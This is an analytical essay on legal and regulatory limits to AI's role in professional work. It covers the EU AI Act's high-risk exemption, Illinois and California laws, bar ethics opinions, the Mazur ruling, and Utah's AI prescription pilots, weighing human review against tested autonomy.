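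The European rule is stricter than OPM's reading of the US federal test, under which a tool for screening job applicants can avoid the high-impact label if an official reads each application in full. It prevents a vendor from escaping its duties by adding an "approve" button. It also puts a tool in the same class whether the agency using it is careful or careless, although a careful agency should find it easier to meet the oversight duty.

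### Profiling, linked systems and agents

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if its task would otherwise be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, but predicting whether a tenant is likely to commit fraud would be. The rule can also protect staff. In one example from the European Commission, an employer uses AI to look for inconsistencies in its recruiters' past decisions. That task might otherwise be exempt as pattern detection, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it cannot be exempt.

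Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. If several tools together materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission treats them as one system. Its example is a tool for judges that extracts and groups the facts of similar claims, finds earlier decisions, and suggests text for the judgment. The first function could be exempt by itself, but the three together are high-risk. The same principle applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

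If the agency buys an agent that sorts the tenant's letters, builds the timeline, finds the law and proposes a decision, the whole agent is high-risk, including the sorting. An indexing tool could still be exempt if it were separate and its output went to a caseworker. It would probably lose the exemption if its output went to the component that proposes the decision.

The provider of a general-purpose chatbot may never have intended it for benefit claims. If a caseworker pastes the tenant's file into one and asks whether she qualifies, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report warns that this can happen when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool, or creates an agent, for a high-risk purpose. The agency would then have to assess, document and register a system it did not develop.

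### The Illinois therapy law

Illinois has a task-based rule for a single profession. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, divides the work around psychotherapy into administrative support, supplementary support and therapy itself.

Administrative support includes scheduling appointments, processing insurance claims and drafting messages about practical arrangements. Supplementary support includes keeping client records and therapy notes, finding outside services for a client, and analysing anonymised data for trends. A licensed professional must review that analysis. A licensed professional may use AI for both kinds of support but remains fully responsible for the results. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first be told in writing that AI will be used and why, and must consent.

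The restrictions on therapy are much tighter. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. It may produce a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. A violation can cost up to $10,000.

Review has different effects under Illinois law and the EU guidelines. Illinois permits an AI-written treatment plan if a licensed professional approves it, but it bans some uses regardless of review, such as having a chatbot conduct therapy. Under the EU guidelines, a recommendation does not count as preparation even after review, but a system that makes recommendations is still legal if it meets the high-risk requirements.

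Illinois and the European Commission both treat notes of a conversation fairly leniently. Illinois counts therapy notes as supplementary support, although they may shape the next session. The European Commission would exempt a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a caseworker and an applicant, as long as the caseworker is present and able to check the summary. A therapist or caseworker who was in the room can notice omissions in the notes, an advantage that someone reading a summary of 60 unfamiliar pages lacks.

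### Sorting the appeal for the caseworker

The nine steps of the tenant's appeal fall into three groups. In free preparation, staff can use the AI's output without checking each item, because errors are usually easy to notice and the originals are still available. In preparation to be checked, a qualified person compares the output with the sources before relying on it. In reserved work, a qualified person reasons from the sources, and AI helps only with material or wording.

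These groups are stricter than EU law in some respects. A high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements may lawfully recommend or even make a decision on a benefit. An exempt task may still need checking because an error in it could decide the case.

For the agency's caseworker, the steps sort as follows:

1. Sort the letters: free. The AI puts them in fixed folders, such as medical evidence and proof of income, and marks possible duplicates without deleting them.
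2. Build a timeline: to be checked. In the guidelines' section on courts, a chronology drawn from the evidence is not high-risk if the system draws no conclusions from it. But a missing date could still change the result here.
3. Find the legal test: to be checked. The AI lists the provisions and internal guidance on this benefit. The caseworker confirms that they are current and works out how they apply.
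4. Pick out the important letters: reserved. This is the same judgement as marking documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful".
5. Draft the reply: reserved. The reasons in the reply are the agency's reasons for its decision, so the caseworker writes them. The AI may then correct the language and list facts in the file that the draft does not address.
6. Estimate the prospects: reserved. For the agency, asking whether the appeal should succeed amounts to asking whether its own decision was right.
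7. Decide whether to restore the benefit: reserved.
8. Sign: reserved.
9. Label the document: free for "draft" on the AI's own output, reserved for any label that describes what a person has done.

Reserving the choice of letters for the caseworker is practical with a file of this size, because they can read all 60 pages in two hours at two minutes a page. A file of 2,000 pages would take nearly 67 hours, so an agency could not apply the rule in the same way. The caseworker could instead search for particular names, dates or conditions. The European Commission generally does not count keyword searches by judges as high-risk, but it does count a system that analyses the facts of a case to select the relevant precedents. A search can still miss something, but the caseworker knows which words they searched for.

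### Sorting it for the adviser

The EU rules treat the adviser's tools differently from the start. The benefits category covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf, and the European Commission says that AI used by parties and their lawyers falls outside the category for courts. A tool that drafted the tenant's whole appeal would therefore fall outside both. The adviser argues a case that someone else will decide. Bad advice can still cost the tenant her home, however, so the sorting has to follow what each step contributes to the adviser's own work:

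1. Sort the letters: free, in the same way as for the caseworker.
2. Build a timeline: to be checked. The AI may record the date on the decision letter, but the adviser should work out when the 14 days end. The answer may depend on whether the period starts when the agency sends the letter or when the tenant receives it.
3. Find the legal test: to be checked. The AI may also suggest how the test applies to the tenant, provided that the adviser reads the law it cites before using the argument.
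4. Pick out the important letters: to be checked. The AI may suggest the letters that help the tenant and those that hurt her, and the adviser looks through the rest.
5. Draft the appeal: to be checked. The adviser chooses the grounds and the AI drafts from them. A qualified person reviews the result before the tenant receives it, as Anthropic's policy also requires.
6. Estimate the prospects: reserved. The AI may list arguments for both sides, but the tenant could abandon a good appeal because of a pessimistic estimate, so it has to come from someone who has read the file.
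7. Decide whether to appeal: reserved to the tenant, even if the adviser is better qualified to judge the case.
8. Sign: reserved to the tenant, or to the adviser where the rules allow a representative to sign.
9. Label the document: the same as for the caseworker.

The main differences are in picking out letters and drafting. The caseworker must do both without AI, while the adviser may use AI for them if the results are checked. The caseworker has to weigh evidence for and against the tenant fairly, so choosing what matters is already part of the decision. The adviser chooses letters to persuade a caseworker who also has the file and is supposed to consider all of it.

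An error is also easier to correct on the adviser's side, at least in principle. The caseworker may still find a helpful letter that the adviser's AI overlooked, but if the agency's AI overlooks it, the tenant has to discover this from the decision and object in time. However, the caseworker may look only at the grounds raised in the appeal, so the adviser's selection and draft still need qualified review.

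### What keeps preparation bounded

A preparation tool can easily start making judgements. For example, a vendor might add a feature that puts the most relevant letters at the top, and the caseworker may welcome it without noticing that it moves the tool into the high-risk class. Five conditions help keep a tool to preparation.

1. Fixed sources. The caseworker or adviser chooses the documents, and the AI adds nothing from the internet or other people's cases. The European Commission similarly would not exempt a summary that introduces elements missing from the applicant's own statements.
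2. Page references. Each entry in the timeline gives the page it came from, so that a reader can check it in seconds. A date that the AI has inferred from context needs a note saying so.
3. Nothing hidden or ranked. Documents stay in date or file order, and all of them remain visible. A summary has to leave things out, so it should end with a list of the pages it did not use.
4. Gaps listed. The AI reports illegible pages, missing enclosures and letters that other letters mention but the file does not contain. It does not say what the gaps mean for the case.
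5. No sending. The output goes only to the person who asked for it, and the AI cannot email the tenant, file the appeal or change the agency's records.

The ban on sending is stricter than the European Commission's guidelines, which would allow an exempt system to flag an incomplete form so that the agency returns it to the applicant. A caseworker should confirm the flag before anyone returns the form. Returning a form without this check seems harmless when there is no deadline, but if the system wrongly flagged the tenant's appeal as incomplete on the thirteenth day, she might get it back too late to file again.

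An organisation can enforce some of these conditions through software. An agent that can only read one folder and has no email account cannot search the internet or send anything. The ban on ranking is harder to enforce, because a summary can rank letters implicitly, for example by giving one four lines and another half a line.

A reviewer who checks only the page references won't find a letter that the AI left out, but can find it by opening the pages listed as unused. Even a complete and accurate timeline may sway a reader through what it emphasizes, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments.

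### Classification by the provider

Article 6(3) leaves the classification to the provider, and the provider avoids considerable cost if its system is exempt. A company that sells summarising software to benefits agencies decides whether the summaries materially influence decisions. If it concludes that they do not, the agency is also exempt from its duties under the high-risk rules, including the duty to tell the tenant that it used AI. The tenant has no part in the classification and may never learn of it.

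The EU does provide some checks. Before selling the system, the provider must document its purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which exemption applies and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council simplified the registration requirement but kept it because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can demand the provider's assessment, evaluate the system and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

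Business groups have raised the opposite concern, that the draft left legal uncertainties and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, among them general-purpose AI (Borak, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, 2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke also found that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). A narrow exemption makes it harder for a provider to defend a convenient classification, but an authority still has to notice the system and investigate it.

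Self-classification also occurs outside the task view, since US federal agencies rate their own uses of AI under OMB's test. But a claim about a task is often easier for a buyer to check. The agency could run the software on twenty closed files and see whether it ranks letters, omits them or recommends an outcome. To find omissions, a caseworker would first list the relevant letters in each file without seeing the software's output. The agency would then need to check how its staff use the tool. If an exemption depends on caseworkers reading the original reports, the agency can check its access records to see whether they opened those reports before deciding.

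## The view that a qualified person must answer for the work

Suppose a tenant appeals a day late because an AI-written timeline gave the wrong deadline. Even if the vendor classified its software correctly, she needs someone who owed her careful work and has to answer for the mistake. For this reason, many lawyers, doctors and accountants accept AI's help with most tasks, as long as a qualified person answers for the result.

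A licence gives a person duties, such as keeping clients' secrets and putting their interests first. It also lets a regulator suspend a careless lawyer or end her career. Insurance often comes with the licence, so an injured client can recover more than the lawyer owns. None of this can apply to software. Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey*, a commentary on an English ruling about unchecked AI research, compares generative AI to a very capable but unsupervised paralegal. It notes that AI cannot hold a practising certificate, face a regulator or answer an allegation of contempt of court.

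The argument is weakest on insurance. England requires solicitors' firms to carry it, but most US states do not require lawyers to. Software companies can buy insurance too, and customers can sue them. But a vendor has never met the tenant, owes her no loyalty and often limits its liability by contract.

### What bar associations ask of lawyers

Formal Opinion 512 (2024) was the American Bar Association's first ethics opinion on generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules for lawyers. It applies existing duties such as competence, confidentiality, honesty to courts and reasonable fees. Under the opinion, a lawyer may not rely on AI alone for tasks that call for professional judgement. How much checking the lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not always read them all, if she has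 tested the tool on some contracts and found its summaries accurate.

State bars have mostly built on the same duties since then. According to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), Alabama's 2026 opinion creates no new duties but calls for lawyers to verify all AI-generated legal analysis and citations. A lawyer who adopts a tool without finding out what it can get wrong has already failed in the duty of competence. In October 2026, the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put supervision of automated systems under the same heading as supervision of non-lawyers and vendors, and included a separate guideline for AI agents. Keckley (2026) reported in *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* that a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework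 in the Model Rules, the American Bar Association's template for state rules.

Bar bodies disagree about how much of the AI's output a lawyer has to check. California's bar proposed adding a comment on AI to its competence rule. The first draft, described in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have ruled out checking only a sample of the contract summaries. After public comments, the drafters instead asked lawyers to use professional judgement about every aspect of AI use and to verify the legal authorities they cite. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out this second version, which was open for comment until August and appears to leave room for sampling. However, the bar's separate *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative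 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings".

California's guidance and a proposed Florida Bar opinion also disagree about whether some tasks are off limits to AI agents. California's guidance asks for more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. Under it, a lawyer may not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own, or give legal advice without meaningful supervision and review. That seems to allow an agent to exchange settlement offers if a lawyer approves each one. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that the Florida opinion is stricter and says AI agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement.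 An ethics committee is due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England, treats the use of AI as outsourcing. A barrister therefore remains responsible for the work, and the amount of scrutiny should match the potential harm, according to Mondaq's *The BSB Have Released AI Guidance. Should The SRA Follow Suit?*.

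### Unqualified staff in England: the Mazur case

The older question of how much work a lawyer may hand to someone without a licence reached the English courts again in a dispute over legal fees. Charles Russell Speechlys used another law firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, to pursue two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, Peter Middleton, issued the proceedings although he was not authorised to conduct litigation, as Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* recounts.

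In 2025 a High Court judge held that unauthorised staff could assist a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Doing so would be a criminal offence. The Court of Appeal overturned this ruling on 31 March 2026. The court's summary of its judgment, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), defines the "conduct of litigation" as the tasks and "carrying on" that conduct as directing, controlling and being responsible for them. A solicitor who keeps control and responsibility is therefore the one carrying on the litigation, even if a paralegal performs every task.

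The solicitor must still arrange proper supervision, and the regulators decide the details. The judges expected some work to need approval before anything is done. For routine work, regular meetings and checking samples may be enough. In its *Response to Mazur v CILEX judgment* (2026), the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which had argued for the stricter reading, welcomed the clarity and promised to review its guidance.

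The case concerned delegation to people, and the judges did not decide how far a solicitor may delegate to AI. Their reasoning extends fairly easily to software, because software cannot take over responsibility from the solicitor. Their example of light supervision, a regular meeting, fits AI less well. A paralegal can use the meeting to mention a doubt about a file, but in the Bell's palsy test, doubt about the diagnosis appeared in the AI's reasoning without changing its advice.

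The English rule also covers less than its name suggests. The parties broadly agreed that giving legal advice about court proceedings, gathering evidence and writing to the other side were unlikely to count as conducting litigation, whereas starting a claim does. Because responsibility under the rule depends more on the formal step than on the harm, an unauthorised adviser could probably tell a tenant to abandon a good claim without any solicitor answering for the advice, although it might harm her as much as a badly drafted claim form.

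People who represent themselves may conduct their own litigation, but the Court of Appeal confirmed that they cannot delegate it to an unauthorised third party. This could be a problem for a company that offers to run such a person's case with an AI agent, because no authorised person would be responsible for the case.

### Doctors and insurers in California

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI output informs a patient's care. The bill was signed on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

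The law also forbids them to let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language news report, lists prescribing drugs and ordering tests as examples. AI also may not direct unlicensed staff in performing such a function. For example, a clinic could not hire an untrained assistant to examine patients on a chatbot's instructions. Trainees may still use AI in a supervised course of study.

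Documentation and communication are exempt if they involve no professional judgement. The law lists reminders, notices that a patient's record has changed, and help for patients looking for information. AI could therefore tell a patient that her blood results have arrived, but telling her that they are nothing to worry about would involve professional judgement.

Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. The March version would have banned AI from any activity that required a licensed professional's judgement (California Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026). That could have stopped a radiologist from using software that marks possible tumours on a scan. By late April, the bill allowed AI to support a decision, but health facilities would have to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional exercised independent judgement when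 approving the decision (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). The July amendments deleted the first duty and weakened the second (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). Employers would now have to protect the professional's ability to use judgement, rather than ensure that the professional uses it.

Suppose a doctor accepts 40 AI recommendations in a row without opening a chart. The hospital would have broken the law under the April wording, but it may have complied with the enacted wording if the doctor had access to the charts, enough time and the freedom to disagree. A regulator could still argue that the AI was performing a licensed function independently, because the doctor did not really review its recommendations. The law does not define "independently", so the outcome is hard to predict.

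SB 1120, a California law in force since January 2025, sets out what the professional must do when a health insurer uses AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, must decide whether the treatment is necessary, taking into account the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Under this rule, a skin specialist who has never treated heart disease could not reject a heart operation, despite holding a medical licence.

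### Signing a tax return

US tax law specifies what a signature on a return asserts. Treasury regulations require the paid preparer with primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy to sign it, and the taxpayer signs as well. The taxpayer declares, under penalty of perjury, that she has examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. The preparer makes the same declaration, based on all the information the preparer has.

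The preparer does not claim to have audited the client and may normally rely in good faith on the figures the client supplies, but must ask questions if they seem incorrect or incomplete. If a part-time courier claims to have driven 90,000 miles for work in a year, the preparer has to ask about it. The same duty applies when AI fills in the form, and a preparer who signs without looking at the figures cannot meet it because they won't notice an absurd one.

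Federal law does not require a licence to prepare tax returns for pay, but paid preparers need an identification number from the tax authority and can face penalties for taking an unreasonable position on a return. The tax system therefore makes a named person answerable without first testing whether that person is competent.

### What meaningful review requires

A professional's signature on a tenant's appeal gives the tenant someone to blame, but it doesn't improve the appeal unless the person who signed has checked it. For the signature to do more than assign blame, the reviewer must be able to find errors and keep them out of the final appeal, and others must be able to tell later whether the reviewer tried.

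1. **Competence in the field.** The reviewer has to recognise a wrong answer, which takes knowledge of the particular kind of case. A property lawyer may know less about disability benefits than an experienced adviser with no law degree. The reviewer also needs to know how the tool tends to fail, as the bars in Alabama and California both require.
2. **Access to the sources.** An AI summary can be clear, consistent and wrong, and the reviewer can discover this only by comparing it with the file. The judges in the English case on unchecked research held that lawyers must check such work against authoritative sources before using it. Mondaq warns that AI may not have considered every page of a large bundle, or opened the attachments, and may not mention this unless someone asks.
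3. **Time.** ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. But if the figure is right, a rule that only a doctor may reject a claim would have changed nothing, because doctors were already signing the rejections.
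4. **Power to refuse.** A reviewer who risks her job by disagreeing with the software has little reason to look for errors. Another California bill, AB 2575, would have stopped employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding AI output, or for relying on it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described this protection in May. The governor vetoed the bill, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).
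5. **A record.** It should show who reviewed the output, which sources they opened, and what they changed or rejected. Without it, a regulator cannot distinguish a careful reviewer who missed something from one who never looked, and a careful reviewer has no way to defend herself. A record showing that a reviewer has approved 500 outputs and changed none should also prompt a manager to find out why.

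These requirements depend on each other. A reviewer with the whole file and no time is no better off than one with only the summary. The employer, not the reviewer, also controls most of these requirements. If a legal aid office gives an adviser 70 appeals to check in one afternoon, it would be unfair to discipline only the adviser for a missed deadline. Mondaq expects the English regulator to ask the solicitor what went wrong and to ask managers for evidence of training, approved tools and oversight.

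### A light check and a full check

Reviewing everything in equal depth would waste the reviewer's time on work where errors matter little. A light check could suit a retail chain that needs the end dates of its 500 shop leases to plan next year's budget. Its lawyer has AI extract the dates, then reads 40 leases herself and compares the results. If she finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%, which would mean about 30 wrong dates among the other 460. This is acceptable for a budget, as long as a lawyer reads each lease before the company acts on it. If the company sent notices to its landlords straight from the AI's list, it could lose a shop because of one wrong date.

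The tenant's appeal needs a full check. The adviser reads all 60 pages and works out the deadline before looking at the AI's date, so that the AI's answer does not influence hers. She then compares each factual claim in the draft with the letter it came from, reads the legal provisions it cites, and looks for helpful evidence that the draft leaves out. Finally, she notes what she changed and goes through the grounds of appeal with the tenant. The reading alone takes about two hours. The Stanford essay allows 20 minutes for reviewing a set of drafts, which would leave 20 seconds a page and no time for the draft itself.

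### Does licensing protect the public or the professions?

Professionals have a financial interest in this view, because a rule that a licensed person must review AI's output guarantees them work. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing lets members of an occupation restrict competition at the public's expense. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), cited estimates that licensing raises prices by 3% to 16%. It also noted that most research had not found that licensing improves quality or safety, though quality is hard to measure. These studies predate generative AI and cover many occupations in which mistakes do less harm than in medicine or law.

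High prices can leave people with no help. In *The Justice Gap* (2022), the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Many tenants would therefore file no appeal if they could not use one that AI drafted and nobody reviewed. A rule requiring review protects them from bad drafts, but it may leave them worse off if they cannot find a reviewer.

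The debate over AB 1979 was partly about jobs. The bill's sponsor was the California Nurses Association, whose members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI around the time the bill passed, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). The union's president told reporters that nurses feared hospital managers were replacing their work with AI. World Journal reported that neither the union nor the bill's author gave an example of a current use that the law would prohibit. Farouk (2026) argued for the hospitals in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI tools assist clinicians, save lives and reduce burnout. Hospitals also have a financial interest, since software costs less than nurses. Their association became neutral after lawmakers narrowed the bill.

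A safety concern can be valid even if the people raising it have a financial motive. In July, another union complained to state and federal authorities that Kaiser was using an algorithm to recommend levels of mental health care without a licensed clinician overseeing it. Kaiser told reporters that its clinicians make the care decisions. If the complaint is right, patients could suffer regardless of why the union made it.

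The professions' main reply is that clients often cannot judge the quality of what they buy. A tenant, for example, may be unable to tell a good legal argument from a plausible bad one, and may learn the difference only when she loses her home. In most markets, bad sellers lose customers over time, but that happens too late to help her. Licensing tests professionals' competence before they take clients, and the threat of discipline gives them a reason to remain careful.

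They can also reply that a duty to answer for the work does not require professionals to do all of it. CILEX, the body for legal executives, brought the Mazur appeal, for example, and its chief executive called the result a victory for access to justice and for consumers as well as for its members, according to Legal Cheek's *Appeal Court saves litigation rights of trainees and legal execs* (2026). Lankester, writing in the Law Gazette, said the ruling reassured publicly funded services that rely on supervised caseworkers. But the Law Society, which represents solicitors, supported the stricter reading.

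Ethics rules give clients some protection on price. The State Bar of California tells lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they spend, even when AI has shortened the task. Formal Opinion 512 adds that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable when AI has made the work much faster. Neither rule stops a lawyer from raising her hourly rate, so clients may still depend on competition for lower prices.

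The reply is a stronger argument for having a competent person answer for the work than for requiring a licence for every task. Tax preparers answer for returns without a federal licence, and experienced advisers without law degrees can represent people in some benefit appeals. A legal aid office could let such an adviser review the tenant's appeal and sign for it where the rules allow. The office would carry the insurance, and a lawyer would handle the difficult cases. The tenant would have someone to hold responsible, and the office could help more people than if its two lawyers had to review every file.

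## The view that tested systems may act without review of every case

A full check of the tenant's appeal takes more than two hours. Some people argue that reviewers can start by checking all of an AI system's cases, record how often they disagree with it, and check fewer cases as its record improves. Medical residents gain independence in much the same way.

One argument for this view is that it saves time. A doctor who spends three minutes on each of 10,000 prescription renewals spends 500 hours, while checking one in ten takes 50. The other argument is that a duty of review does not help patients who cannot get an appointment. Supporters therefore compare the AI with what those patients would otherwise receive, which may be a hurried check or no treatment.

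This view conflicts with Anthropic's policy, which allows some favourable decisions without prior review but requires it for choosing a treatment, however well the system performs in tests.

### The realistic alternative in Utah

Utah has gone further with this idea than most places. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

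The memorandum also describes how patients get repeat prescriptions now. Often a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests and gives each one little attention. A Utah pharmacist may issue an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The office concluded that requiring the AI to see a patient's full medical record would set a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet.

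The comparison is fair but incomplete. The office acknowledged that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them. It also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the AI handles, and that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. It is therefore plausible that the AI does better than doctors working through a queue of renewal requests, but nobody has measured this.

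Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicine as prescribed. That figure includes people who stop because of side effects or forget their pills. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company that runs the first pilot, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, in which he includes the drug's price.

### The Doctronic and Nolla pilots

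Pavelle's company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

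Nolla Health's pilot, which opened in October 2026, lets an AI choose a patient's first acne prescription. The patient scans their face with an app and answers a medical questionnaire, and the AI scores the acne and picks a cream or gel. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts the price at about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, compared with $150 to $300 for a dermatologist visit. The company says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and 11 of the state's counties have none, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

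Several of the conditions for Nolla are tighter. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the pass marks, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists the patients it excludes.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | First prescriptions and renewals of eight acne creams and gels |
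| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics | Under-18s, severe acne, pregnancy, weakened immune systems |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Final phase | Doctor reviews 5–10% each month | Doctor reviews at least 10% |
| Test for moving to the next phase | Named measures, but no pass marks | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stop" |
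| Reporting harm | Any adverse outcome the company learns of | Adverse events within 24 hours |

A hard stop is a fact about the patient, such as pregnancy, that rules out the drug. KDXU reports that the doctor draws the sample weekly in Nolla's final phase, but HealthDay reports that the doctor draws it monthly.

Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement without cause, and the office can change its terms or cancel the pilot if it sees a safety problem. But the agreement does not specify how many errors would trigger a change or cancellation. A fixed threshold would be safer, because officials who have promoted a pilot may find it hard to admit that it is failing.

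In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned of only after the launch. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient may otherwise stay on the wrong drug for months or years. State officials refused, arguing mainly that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That review answers the objection only for the first phase, which the pilot is meant to move beyond. Nolla met the board before its own launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

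### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the rest, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one doctor found renewal appropriate. The AI therefore recommended a renewal that neither doctor accepted on the information available in about two of every 100 requests. Doctors also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

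If Doctronic had to meet Nolla's 95% mark, it would fail on the first doctor's judgement alone but pass once the second doctor's was counted. Utah now expects companies to publish both how often the AI disagrees with doctors and how often doctors disagree with each other, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Without the second figure, nobody can tell whether a 9% disagreement rate reflects a weak system or ordinary differences between doctors.

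The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a hospital stopped a drug last month and the patient did not mention it, the pharmacy database may still show an active prescription, in which case the AI and the doctor would agree but both be wrong. The office decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently.

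About three months after the launch, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways to exploit the system by deliberately misleading it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements to later phases. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch.

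### Garfield AI

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm built around an AI system called Garfield AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its prices start at a few pounds for a letter. Many of these businesses would otherwise write off the money, because a solicitor could cost more than the debt.

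Before authorising the firm, the regulator asked how it would check quality, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented content. The system may not propose case law, where language models are prone to invent sources, and it needs the client's approval before taking a step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, said around the launch that he was checking every output and planned to move to sampling.

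The firm therefore combines this view with the previous one, making a qualified person responsible for all the work without that person necessarily reading all of it. The client's approval is a limited safeguard, since a café owner can confirm the amount of an invoice but probably not whether the claim is legally sound. The alleged debtor faces a greater risk because they never chose the AI, and the court can enter judgment against them if they fail to respond to a mistaken claim.

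### What a clean record proves

A regulator that wants to relax review has to decide how many cases a system must be tested on first. If a system makes a serious error in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it makes none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3%, the chance of no serious errors in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test of 100 cases with no serious errors therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of cases.

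| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Errors in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first phase) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two phases) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But the limits hold only under assumptions that a real pilot can easily violate.

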